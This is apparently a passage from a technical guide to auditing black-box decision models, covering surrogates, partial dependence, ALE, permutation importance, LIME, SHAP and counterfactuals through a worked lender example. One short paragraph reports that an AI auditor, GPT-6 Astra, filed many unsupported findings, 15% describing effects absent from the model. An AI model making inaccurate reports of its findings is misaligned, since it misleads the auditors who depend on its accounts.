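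where an error counts as +1 if the surrogate approves someone whom the black box refuses, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if they agree. The high-income rule wrongly approves 5% of group A and 20% of group B, so its gap is 5 − 20 = −15 points off, which turns 15 into 0. The postcode rule wrongly refuses the same shares, so its gap is 15 points too high. Even equal fidelity in both groups would not guarantee the right gap, because the errors could be approvals in one group and refusals in the other. An auditor should therefore report wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately.

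Dai and colleagues propose testing the surrogate directly by calculating the gap from its decisions and from the black box's, and accepting it only if the two gaps differ by less than a set tolerance. All three short rules fail this test at any tolerance below 15 points. An auditor who can run the test already has the true gap, and should report it and use the surrogate only to look for the gap's cause.

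Examining the mismatches is often the quickest way to find that cause. Guidotti and colleagues observe that researchers seldom study the exceptions to an explanation, although these can be more informative than the explanation. The high-income rule's mismatches are all refused applicants with a short history and a flagged postcode, so they reveal the two features that the rule left out.

If the surrogate is a tree, the auditor can also report the fidelity of each leaf. The high-income rule matches the model for everyone with low income but only 75% of those with high income, and the applicant in the example refusal needs to know the second figure. Johansson and colleagues estimate these figures from a separate set of records and give each an interval, which is wide where the estimate is uncertain. They tried this on a network with 91,456 parameters that predicts whether a molecule blocks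 a liver enzyme. Chemists can see from the resulting tree which branches they can trust as an account of the network.

Training several surrogates also helps, because the auditor can then check the cases on which they disagree. The three short rules agree on 625 applicants and are correct about all of them. They disagree on three rows of the lender's table, and each rule is wrong about one of those rows. Three queries to the lender, one for each row, would show which rule is wrong on each. Surrogates for a larger model can agree and still be wrong, so the auditor should also query some cases on which they agree.

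Retraining is a less dependable fix. Balagopalan and colleagues rebalanced the training data so that each group had the same number of records, but this did not consistently reduce the differences in fidelity, and in one case it substantially increased them, using data on intensive-care patients. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recommends explanation methods that account for differences between the groups' data, or models that are transparent from the start.

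The auditor can test anything the surrogate suggests on the black box itself. GPT-6 Astra's reports on the stroke models show why this matters. Liu and Yang had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, and GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed, mostly because the effect was real but too small to pass, and 15% described something that the program could not find in the model.

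## Measuring how each input changes the model's output

The most direct way to test whether a feature affects the model's output is to change its value and run the model again. Inspection methods do this for a set of records. They differ in how they choose the new values and how they summarise the results, and each can miss effects that another would find.

### Partial dependence

To calculate partial dependence, which the statistician Friedman introduced in 2001, an auditor gives every record the same value of one feature, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's outputs:

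PD(v) = [f(v, r₁) + f(v, r₂) + … + f(v, rₙ)] / n

Here f is the model, v is the chosen value and rᵢ stands for the other features of record i. The auditor repeats the calculation for several values of v and plots the averages.

Changing everyone's postcode from unflagged to flagged cuts the example lender's approvals from 50% to 25%. Changing everyone's income from low to high raises approvals from 0% to 75%, and changing everyone's history from short to long raises them from 25% to 50%.

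*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) used such curves to check a model of prostate cancer survival trained on 68,345 records. Clinicians expect survival to fall steadily as tumour stage, the blood marker PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern (a grade of the cancer cells) rise. The model's curves went up and down, even in ranges with plenty of data. A second model, trained with constraints based on clinical knowledge, had the same accuracy score (an AUC of 0.77), so that score could not have revealed the problem.

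### Individual curves

A partial dependence plot shows an average, so it can hide opposite effects in different records. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated data in which raising one feature by a unit added 5 to the outcome for half of the records and subtracted 5 for the other half. The partial dependence plot was almost flat, although the feature affected every record. The paper proposed drawing a separate curve for each record, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves.

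One test of this method used data from a trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. On average, the model predicted the same result for both treatments, but switching an individual patient's treatment changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, a spread equal to almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones. These patterns describe the model and don't establish which treatment works better, especially as the model explained only about 40% of the variation in the data used to fit it.

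For the example lender, 750 of the 1,000 individual curves for postcode are flat. The other 250 belong to people with high income and a short history, who account for the whole drop in the average from 50% to 25%. An auditor who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that a flagged postcode makes every applicant less likely to get a loan.

If we plot each person's score against one feature, curves that are not parallel indicate an interaction, meaning that the feature's effect depends on another feature. A long history adds 30 points for people with high income and 10 for everyone else, so the curves for history are not parallel. The curves for postcode are parallel because a flagged postcode lowers everyone's score by 10 points.

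With thousands of records, the curves can form what *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls a "spaghetti plot". Goldstein and colleagues make such plots easier to read by starting all the curves from the same point and colouring them by a second feature.

### Inputs that no real person has

Partial dependence and individual curves both combine a chosen value with a person's real features, which may produce an impossible record. To plot the effect of a 30-year credit history, an auditor has to assign one to every applicant, including those aged 21. The training data contain no such record, so the model's output for it is unreliable. The same problem may have distorted the prostate cancer curves, since stage, PSA and Gleason pattern tend to rise together.

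All eight combinations of features occur among the example applicants. If nobody with a high income lived in a flagged postcode, partial dependence would still give an approval rate of 25% for flagged postcodes, but all of those approvals would come from hypothetical applicants with high incomes and flagged postcodes.

Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each case's actual value on its curve. In a model of wine quality, the predicted scores of many low-alcohol wines fell as pH rose and then turned upward, but the marks showed that none of these wines had a pH in the range where the scores rose.

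Averaging the outputs only over people who have each value avoids impossible inputs, but it mixes a feature's effect with the effects of other features. The lender approves 45% of group A and 30% of group B, so a plot of these averages would make group appear to affect the model's output, even though the model doesn't use it.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems:

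1. Divide the feature's range into narrow intervals.
2. For each person in an interval, run the model with the feature at the upper end and at the lower end, keeping the person's other features, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest.

As a formula, before a constant is subtracted to centre the curve:

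ALE(x) = sum, over the intervals up to x, of the average of [f(upper end, rᵢ) − f(lower end, rᵢ)]

A 21-year-old is now used only in the intervals for short histories. Each difference compares a person with a slightly altered copy, so the effects of the other features largely cancel out.

Apley tested ALE on 200 simulated records with two almost identical features. The partial dependence curves of a decision tree were badly wrong because they relied on combinations of feature values that never occurred, while the ALE curves were close to the truth. ALE is also faster, since it needs only two model runs per record, regardless of the number of intervals. For a model of income trained on 30,162 people in US census data, an ALE curve took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve about 9 minutes. The two curves were nearly identical for this model, so partial dependence is not always misleading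 on real data.

ALE is still an average, so opposite effects can cancel out. It may also differ from partial dependence when correlated features interact. For the model f = x₁x₂, where both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ, the partial dependence of x₁ is zero everywhere, while its ALE is ρ(x₁² − 1)/2. Apley found it unclear which is more meaningful and recommended plotting the two features together.

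In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested explanation methods by adding up the curves each method produced for all features and measuring how well the sum reproduced the model's outputs on new data. They proved that partial dependence gives the best possible sum of this kind if the features are independent, but not if they are dependent. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, performed best on real data with dependent features. An auditor should therefore check how strongly the features are correlated before choosing a method.

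### Shuffling one feature

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts after someone shuffles one feature's values among the records. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, a type of tree ensemble.

An auditor can also count the decisions that change when a feature is shuffled. A different income would change the decision for 75% of the lender's applicants. Shuffling gives half of them a different income, so it changes 37.5% of decisions on average. A different history would change the decision for 25% of applicants, as would a different postcode, so shuffling either feature changes 12.5% of decisions on average.

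Ranking features by loss of accuracy can give a very different order. Suppose again that applicants with a long history would repay and nobody else would. The lender's decisions are then correct for 62.5% of applicants. Shuffling income doesn't change this figure on average, because it corrects as many decisions as it makes wrong. Income therefore has no importance by this measure, although it affects more decisions than any other feature.

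Shuffling can also create combinations of feature values that no real person could have. Some methods avoid this by drawing the new value from people whose other features are similar. But according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), the two approaches often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated, and both have serious shortcomings.

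Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, let the auditor choose what to measure, such as one person's decision or the approval gap between two groups. The influence of a feature on the chosen quantity Q is

influence = Q(real records) − Q(records with random values of the feature)

where each random value comes from the whole population, independently of the person's other features. For the approval gap, random postcodes would put half of each group in flagged areas. The lender would then approve 37.5% of both groups, so the postcode's influence is the entire gap of 15 points. The table compares three measures for the example lender.

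| Feature replaced at random | Decisions changed | Accuracy lost | Approval gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 37.5% | 0 points | 0 points |
| History | 12.5% | 12.5 points | 0 points |
| Postcode | 12.5% | 0 points | 15 points |

In a model that predicted income from census data, Datta and colleagues found that marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between its predictions for men and women. In a model that predicted arrests, a history of drug use was correlated with race, but using it reduced the gap between racial groups. So a feature can be correlated with a protected characteristic without widening the gap between groups.

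Replacing one feature at a time misses the influence of features that change a decision only when several of them change together. For example, an applicant with low income, a short history and a flagged postcode scores 20. No single change raises the score to the 50 needed to change the decision, so each feature has zero influence, even though high income and a long history together would raise the score to 70. Datta and colleagues found that, for more than half of 19,537 people in the census data, no single feature had any influence on the result. They therefore also replaced sets of features and combined the results using Shapley values.

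### Recovering interactions

Two methods from 2026 try to identify which features interact. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) starts from the small differences that ALE averages. When a feature's value is fixed, its effect can differ between people only if it interacts with other features. For example, a long history adds 10 + 20I points to the lender's score. This amount varies with income but not with postcode, so history interacts only with income.

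SAILS fits a curve to these differences for each of the other features. It then uses the curves to work out the form of each interaction, such as whether the interaction is the product of a function of one feature and a function of the other. It worked well for pairs of features in simulations, but less well when features were strongly correlated or when three or more interacted. The lender's decisions involve a three-feature interaction, because a long history changes the decision only for people with both a high income and a flagged postcode.

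In *Beyond feature attribution*, Oh (2026) shuffles features one at a time and in pairs. The interaction between two features is the change in output from shuffling both, minus the sum of the changes from shuffling each alone. In a model of medical insurance charges, Oh found that smoking had almost no effect on its own and mattered mainly in combination with features such as age and body mass index.

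The sign of Oh's measure can be misleading. Suppose an applicant with high income, a long history and an unflagged postcode scores 80, including a 20-point bonus the lender gives for combining high income with a long history. Shuffling income lowers the score by 20 points on average, shuffling history by 15, and shuffling both by 30. The interaction is 30 − (20 + 15) = −5, which Oh would interpret as one feature suppressing the other. It is negative because either shuffle can remove the bonus, so the sum includes that loss twice. Individual curves would reveal the mistake by showing that a long history raises the score more for people with high income.

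Some interactions hardly affect predictions. *Profile-Based Auditing of Domestic Violence Survey Selection Across South Asia* (2026) found that adding products of features to a logistic regression raised its AUC by only 0.0027. But this is an overall figure, so it doesn't rule out a large effect on a small group.

### Indirect influence

All these methods report zero for a feature that the model doesn't use, even if the feature is closely related to the decisions. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender ignores race but uses ZIP codes that act as a proxy for it, so race still influences the decisions indirectly.

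To measure this, they alter the other features just enough that nobody can use them to predict the feature under study. They then run the same model again, without retraining it:

indirect influence = accuracy on the original records − accuracy on the altered records

For a numerical proxy and two groups, each person receives the average of the two groups' values at that person's percentile within their own group. For example, someone at the 90th percentile of group A receives the average of the two groups' 90th percentiles.

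The example lender's only proxy for group is postcode, which is flagged for 20% of group A and 80% of group B. Guessing a person's group from this flag is right 80% of the time. To hide the group, an auditor adds the flag to 150 randomly chosen people in A who lack it and removes it from 150 in B. Half of each group is now flagged, so the guess is right only 50% of the time. On average, 75 of the 1,000 decisions change, all for people with high income and a short history. Measured by changed decisions, the indirect influence of group is 7.5%, while its direct influence is zero.

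Adler and colleagues compared their method with shuffling on a decision tree that predicted income from census data. Shuffling sex or race changed almost no decisions, but also removing information about them from the other features changed 13% of decisions for sex and 8% for race. For education, shuffling changed 2% of decisions and their method changed 35%, because the data recorded education both as a category and as a number, and the tree could use one in place of the other.

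They also found that accuracy was a poor measure for weak models. On data about 1,000 German borrowers, it ranked the features almost arbitrarily, while counting changed decisions gave fairly consistent rankings across three types of model. One limitation is that the method alters each proxy separately, so a combination of altered features might still reveal the hidden one.

A single figure for an input's indirect influence doesn't identify the proxies responsible. *Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and Friedler, 2019) presents a method for finding those proxies and determining which affects the model's output most, either overall or for one person.

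## Explaining one decision by the contribution of each feature

The applicant in the example refusal scored 40, ten points short of a loan. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to a single output, so it can show how much the high income, short history and flagged postcode each counted toward that score, which averages over all applicants cannot show.

The two best-known attribution methods are LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for similar inputs, and SHAP, which applies a rule from game theory for dividing winnings. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey these and related methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. The example refusal supports this, since changing a setting in either method changes which feature appears to matter most.

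### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME). The method is based on the idea that a model too complex to summarise as a whole may still behave simply close to one case.

1. Describe the case by yes-or-no components, such as whether a word appears in a text.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off randomly chosen components.
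3. Run the black box on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original case.
5. Select at most K components and fit a weighted sum of them to the black box's outputs.

The fit minimises

sum over copies z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where f is the black box, g is the weighted sum, D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is a width that the user chooses. A small width makes the fit depend almost entirely on close copies.

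The example lender's features have only two values each, so switching one off means changing it to its other value. If all eight possible inputs have the same weight, the best fit to the scores is

25 + 30I + 20H − 10Z

A weighted sum cannot represent the lender's 20-point bonus for combining high income with a long history, so the fit adds 10 points to each of those features and lowers the constant. The fitted sum is off by 5 points on all eight scores, and gives this applicant 45 instead of 40. It would also be the same for every other applicant, so it is not really a local explanation.

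Now suppose that each feature changed from the applicant's values multiplies a copy's weight by 1/4. The best fit becomes

26.8 + 24I + 26H − 10Z

This formula gives the applicant 40.8, which is much closer, but history now ranks above income. The ranking flips at a multiplier of 1/3, where both coefficients are 25. If D² is the number of changed features, a multiplier of 1/4 corresponds to a width of about 0.85 and a multiplier of 1/3 to about 0.95. A small adjustment to the width, which the applicant never sees, can therefore change which feature ranks first.

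As the multiplier approaches zero, the coefficients approach 20 for income and 30 for history, the true effects of changing each feature alone for this applicant. A very narrow width works here because the fit can use every possible input. With a large model and a random sample of copies, such a narrow width would leave few copies with any real weight, and the coefficients could vary from one run to the next. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) gave an early warning against overlooking the uncertainty in LIME's results.

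The explanation also depends on the limit K. With K = 2, both fits would drop the postcode because it has the smallest coefficient, even though an unflagged postcode alone would have been enough for a loan.

LIME has been most convincing as a way of finding mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This problem could not be seen from the accuracy alone. With 5,000 copies, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees.

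They also acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that fits it well. They suggested measuring the fit's error on the altered copies and showing it to the user. For the example refusal, the 5-point error would be a useful warning, since the applicant is only 10 points short.

### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. To explain a score, researchers treat the features as the players and the score as the winnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017) named this approach SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, explain a score as the sum of a constant and one number per feature, and argued that Shapley's rule is the best way to choose those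 numbers.

The calculation needs a value function, v(S), which gives the average output when only the features in the set S are known. A simple method is to keep the applicant's values for those features and fill in the others from a reference population, the records used as a comparison for the case. With all 1,000 applicants as the reference population, the value function for the example refusal is as follows.

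| Features kept at the applicant's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Income | 60 |
| History | 35 |
| Postcode | 40 |
| Income and history | 45 |
| Income and postcode | 55 |
| History and postcode | 30 |
| All three | 40 |

A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when the feature joins the known ones, taken over every order in which the features could join. For M features,

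φᵢ = sum over sets S without i of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S. With three features, a feature joins first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and after each of the other two in a sixth. For income this gives

φ(income) = (60 − 45)/3 + (45 − 35)/6 + (55 − 40)/6 + (40 − 30)/3 = 12.5

The same calculation gives −12.5 for history and −5 for postcode. The three values add up to −5, the difference between the applicant's score of 40 and the average of 45.

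Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms.

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole difference, here −5.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Linearity: if a model's score is the sum of two other scores, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two scores.

Lundberg and Lee derived the same rule from three properties, one of which is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every set as before, that feature's value must not fall. LIME can violate consistency because its users choose the weights by judgment. Its values can also fail to add up, as when it gave the applicant 45 or 40.8. SHAP's values always add up, but the theorem guarantees only that v is divided consistently, not that v suits the question being asked.

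### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, which means eight sets for three features and more than a million for 20. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed KernelSHAP, which turns the problem into a regression like LIME's. It samples some of the sets, estimates v for each one by filling in the missing features from reference records, and fits a sum of one number per feature. The weight of a set is

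(M − 1) / [C × |S| × (M − |S|)]

where C is the number of sets of that size. The fit must match v exactly when no features are known and when all are known. If it uses every set, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

With ten features, a set of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a set of five gets about 0.0014. With three features, all six partial sets get a weight of 1/3. For the example refusal, the regression returns 12.5, −12.5 and −5, even though its fitted values differ from v by 2.5 points for four of the six sets. These errors occur because a sum of separate contributions cannot represent the bonus for combining income and history.

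SHAP and LIME also weight the copies differently. LIME gives little weight to a copy with nine of its ten features changed, while KernelSHAP gives it as much weight as a copy with one changed. As a result, according to *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019), SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average over everyone, while LIME explains how it differs from an average over similar people. The two methods may therefore disagree because they use different comparisons, even when neither is wrong.

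TreeSHAP is a faster algorithm for tree ensembles. According to Sarpong and Commey, it works through each tree while tracking how every branch contributes to all possible sets at once. Its running time grows with the number of trees × leaves per tree × depth². For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, that product is 230,400, and adding features to the data doesn't increase it.

TreeSHAP has two modes, which can give different values when features are correlated. The path-dependent mode fills in missing features using the shares of training records that followed each branch. The interventional mode fills them in from a separate set of reference records. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases use the interventional mode by default, so an auditor comparing an old SHAP report with a new one should first check which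 mode each used.

### Choosing the reference population

A refused applicant may care more about how they compare with the people who got loans than with the average applicant. The lender can make that comparison by changing only the reference population. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, with this method of filling in feature values, the Shapley values computed against a population are the average of those computed against each of its members. The example lender approves three combinations of features, with 125 people in each.

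- Compared with high income, short history and unflagged postcode (50 points), the applicant loses 10 points for postcode.
- Compared with high income, long history and unflagged postcode (80 points), the applicant loses 30 for history and 10 for postcode.
- Compared with high income, long history and flagged postcode (70 points), the applicant loses 30 for history.

The averages are 0 for income, −20 for history and −6.7 for postcode. Income gets zero because everyone in this reference population has a high income, even though nobody can get a loan without one.

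Using only one of the two groups of applicants as the reference population changes the result again.

| Reference population | Average score | Income | History | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45 | +12.5 | −12.5 | −5 |
| Approved applicants | 66.7 | 0 | −20 | −6.7 |
| Group A | 48 | +12.5 | −12.5 | −8 |
| Group B | 42 | +12.5 | −12.5 | −2 |

The applicant belongs to group B, where 80% of members have the same disadvantage, so a lender could make the postcode look almost irrelevant by comparing members of the group only with each other. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference population is a fault only if the researcher conceals the choice or presents the result as the only correct one. That standard is reasonable for research papers, but an auditor should also be able to choose the population and rerun the calculation, because a lender could fully disclose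 a comparison that is still misleading.

People often misread these values as the effects of changing each feature. Compared with all applicants, the postcode contributes −5, but an unflagged postcode would raise the score by 10. History contributes −12.5, but a long history would raise the score by 30. Income contributes +12.5, but losing the high income would lower the score by 20.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

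Suppose the lender's file also records each applicant's group, which the model never uses. If SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones, as in all the calculations so far, the contribution of group is zero.

The alternative is to fill in missing features from people who share the known ones. If only the applicant's group is known, SHAP now assumes an 80% chance of a flagged postcode instead of 50%. The postcode's expected effect on the score changes from −5 to −8 points. When SHAP then learns that the postcode is flagged, the effect reaches −10. But if it learns the postcode first, the effect goes straight from −5 to −10 and group adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives

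φ(group) = (−3 + 0)/2 = −1.5

φ(postcode) = (−2 − 5)/2 = −3.5

The contributions of income and history stay the same, because both features are independent of group and postcode. An applicant in group A with the same income, history and postcode would also score 40, but would get +1.5 for group and −6.5 for postcode. The two applicants' explanations therefore differ even though the lender treats them identically.

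When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they defined v using correlated filling-in, then assumed that features were independent to make it easier to calculate. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that independent filling-in, which follows from that assumption, should have been the definition. Their example is a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. If both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Correlated filling-in gives each input 0.25, while independent filling-in gives the whole 0.5 to the input that the model uses.

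This result does not break the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v and not to the model. Knowing the second input changes the expected output, so that input is not a dummy in v.

Janzing and colleagues argue from causation. They distinguish an applicant's real features from the values entered into the model. An applicant's real postcode is related to group and much else, but anyone can change the postcode in the input without changing the other inputs. They say we should therefore measure an input's effect on the output by setting that input ourselves and drawing the others from their usual distribution. This requires no theory of how income, postcode and group affect one another in the world.

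Aas and colleagues argue instead that v(S) should reflect correlations between features. They treat v(S) as the best guess of the model's output by someone who knows only the features in S, and that person would use any correlations. They warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Sarpong and Commey add that filling in the other features independently can create impossible records, an objection also raised against partial dependence.

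The experiments in Aas and colleagues' paper cannot settle the matter, because the paper defines the true Shapley values as the ones that account for correlations between features. Its method estimates these values more accurately than KernelSHAP does, but someone who rejects the definition would not accept that measure of accuracy. The concern about impossible records is a stronger argument in general, but it doesn't apply to the example lender, because every combination of group and the three features occurs among the applicants.

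Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. Predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling-in. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's contribution under independent filling-in is its weight × (its value − the average), which is exactly how much the score falls when that feature is set to the average.

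In their other experiment, they looked for causes in the world. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, and trained a model that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Correlated filling-in found more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to genes that the model had left out. Training a model that spreads its weights over correlated features also helped to spread the credit.

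Auditors of a particular lender usually want to know what that lender's model does, so independent filling-in is the better default. Sarpong and Commey also recommend it for tables of records, and would add the correlated version when features have a meaningful structural link. Chen and colleagues suggest that correlated values could reveal a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature. From the value of −1.5, an auditor can tell that group is related to something that lowers the score, but not whether the lender uses group or only postcode. An auditor who also knows that the independent value is zero can tell that the influence is indirect. Chen and colleagues concede that a simple check of correlations can find proxies as well.

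*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting each Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features. For the example refusal, the split could show group as 0 − 1.5 and postcode as −5 + 1.5, with the model's part first.

Correlated filling-in is also harder. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that it requires hard-to-estimate averages over people who share particular features. With 20 yes-or-no features, few applicants match on all the known ones, so researchers have to model the correlations, and errors in that second model affect the explanation. Software such as the shapr package can do this, but according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, the software doesn't supply confidence intervals with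 established guarantees.

### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues argued that having two versions is an irreconcilable problem for Shapley-based attribution. Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful when used for the right purpose. That answers the objection only if the person reading the explanation knows which version it uses, and a bar chart looks the same for both.

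Critics also object that a value of zero can mislead. *Null importance* (2026) notes that its meaning depends entirely on the value function, and that positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose another lender's score includes the terms 5I − 20IH, so high income adds 5 points for people with a short history and subtracts 15 for people with a long one. Again, half of the reference population has a high income and, independently, half has a long history. For an applicant with high income and a short history, income changes v by −2.5 if it joins before history and by +2.5 if it joins after. Income's Shapley value is therefore zero, although losing the high income would lower this applicant's score by 5 points.

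Switching to another additive method does not easily avoid such cases. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can be linear, add up to the total, and satisfy a certain form of faithfulness all at once. One practical response is to publish, alongside the Shapley values, the effect of changing each feature alone. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies* also describes "Shapley residuals", which measure what the Shapley values leave out. With independent filling-in, the residuals capture interactions, such as the lender's income and history bonus.

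Rankings of correlated features can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two correlated features have equal effects and play the same causal role, any model that ranks one higher has an equally accurate counterpart that ranks the other higher. Correlated filling-in doesn't help in that case. When the true effects differed by 0.10, SHAP's ranking of the two features still flipped 48% of the time, and 34% of the time in the SHAP software's interventional mode. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses SHAP to learn which features matter in the world. It matters less for explaining a past refusal, because an equally accurate alternative doesn't change what the lender's model did. But a lender that retrains its model every month could give similar applicants different main reasons for refusal without any real change in its lending.

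Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) raise the most general objection in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They ask what someone who receives an explanation can infer about the model's other predictions. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some patterns of predictions, on a random sample of other inputs, that the original prediction left possible. They prove that SHAP values are uninformative in this sense for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when missing features are filled in independently and the values are exact.

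The proof uses the fact that, with continuous features, one applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can place any finite sample of other people in their own tiny leaves, which contain none of those inputs. The tree can therefore make any predictions for the sample and still produce the same SHAP values for the applicant.

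Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP values become informative if the reader knows a limit on the depth of the tree, because in a tree with few leaves some predictions cannot change without affecting others. SHAP values are also informative for models that divide the inputs into a fixed grid of cells, which is the case closest to the example lender with its eight combinations. A lender could therefore publish the maximum depth of its trees with each explanation. The explanation might still not be useful, because it counts as informative if it rules out even one pattern of predictions.

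### What a report must state

Three people could report different attributions for the example refusal without any making a mistake. To let readers check such results, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist, which they offer as a suggestion and not an agreed standard. Two items are test results, which show whether randomising the model or its training labels changes the attribution and how faithful and stable the attribution is. The other eight could read as follows for the example refusal.

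| What to report | Example refusal |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | The lender's formula; the score, not the decision |
| Features and display | Income, history and postcode; signed points |
| Reference population | All 1,000 applicants |
| Value function | Independent filling-in |
| Sets of features used | All eight |
| Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity |
| Approximation and randomness | None |
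| Known weaknesses | Divides the income and history bonus between two features; gives group zero although postcode is a proxy for it |

The choice of output matters as much as the choice of reference population. If SHAP explains the decision instead of the score, the contributions must add up to the difference between the average approval rate of 37.5% and this applicant's 0%. Income then contributes +20.8 percentage points, and history and postcode contribute −29.2 each. The postcode's contribution goes from the smallest to tied for the largest, because changing either history or postcode would have been enough for approval.

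Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for an invented credit model with 14 features and 1,000 reference records. They state that TreeSHAP computes the values exactly, with no sampling error. This is true for those 1,000 records, but a different random sample would give slightly different values. For the example lender, drawing 1,000 reference records at random from a large population would typically shift the postcode's value by about 0.16 points, and drawing 100 would shift it by about 0.5. A report should therefore identify the reference records, or at least explain how to draw them again.

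An auditor cannot verify an explanation just by checking that its values add up. Against all applicants, 45 + 12.5 − 12.5 − 5 = 40, and against approved applicants, 66.7 + 0 − 20 − 6.7 = 40, so both explanations pass. To recompute either one, the auditor needs the reference records and the ability to query the model. For the example lender, the auditor would need to make eight queries and count how many people in the reference population have each combination of features.

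## Explaining one decision by changes, rules and similar cases

Some methods explain a single decision without feature attributions. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Other methods give a rule that was enough for the decision, or a typical case to compare it with. One decision usually has several correct explanations of each kind, so somebody has to choose which one the applicant sees.

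### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation states the model's output, the values of certain features, and other values that would have produced a different output if everything else had stayed the same. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have offered it if the applicant had earned £45,000.

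To find those values, they keep the model f fixed and search for a new input x′ that solves

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the target output and d is the distance from the actual input x. The search raises λ, the penalty for missing the target, until the output is close enough. The suggested distance is

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

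where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values from the median value. Dividing by it puts pounds of income and years of history on a common scale. Adding absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Each of the example lender's features is split evenly between 0 and 1, so every MAD is 0.5 and each changed feature adds 2 to the distance. With a target score of 50, the search compares these options for the example refusal.

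| Change | Score | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 100λ |
| Unflagged postcode | 50 | 2 |
| Long history | 70 | 400λ + 2 |
| Both | 80 | 900λ + 4 |

Once λ exceeds 0.02, the formula selects the unflagged postcode. A long history is an equally small change, but the formula penalises it for overshooting the target score of 50 by 20 points. If the target is the decision "approve" instead, the two changes tie. The distance also cannot be computed for group A alone. In that group, 80% of people have an unflagged postcode, so the MAD of that feature is zero and the formula divides by zero.

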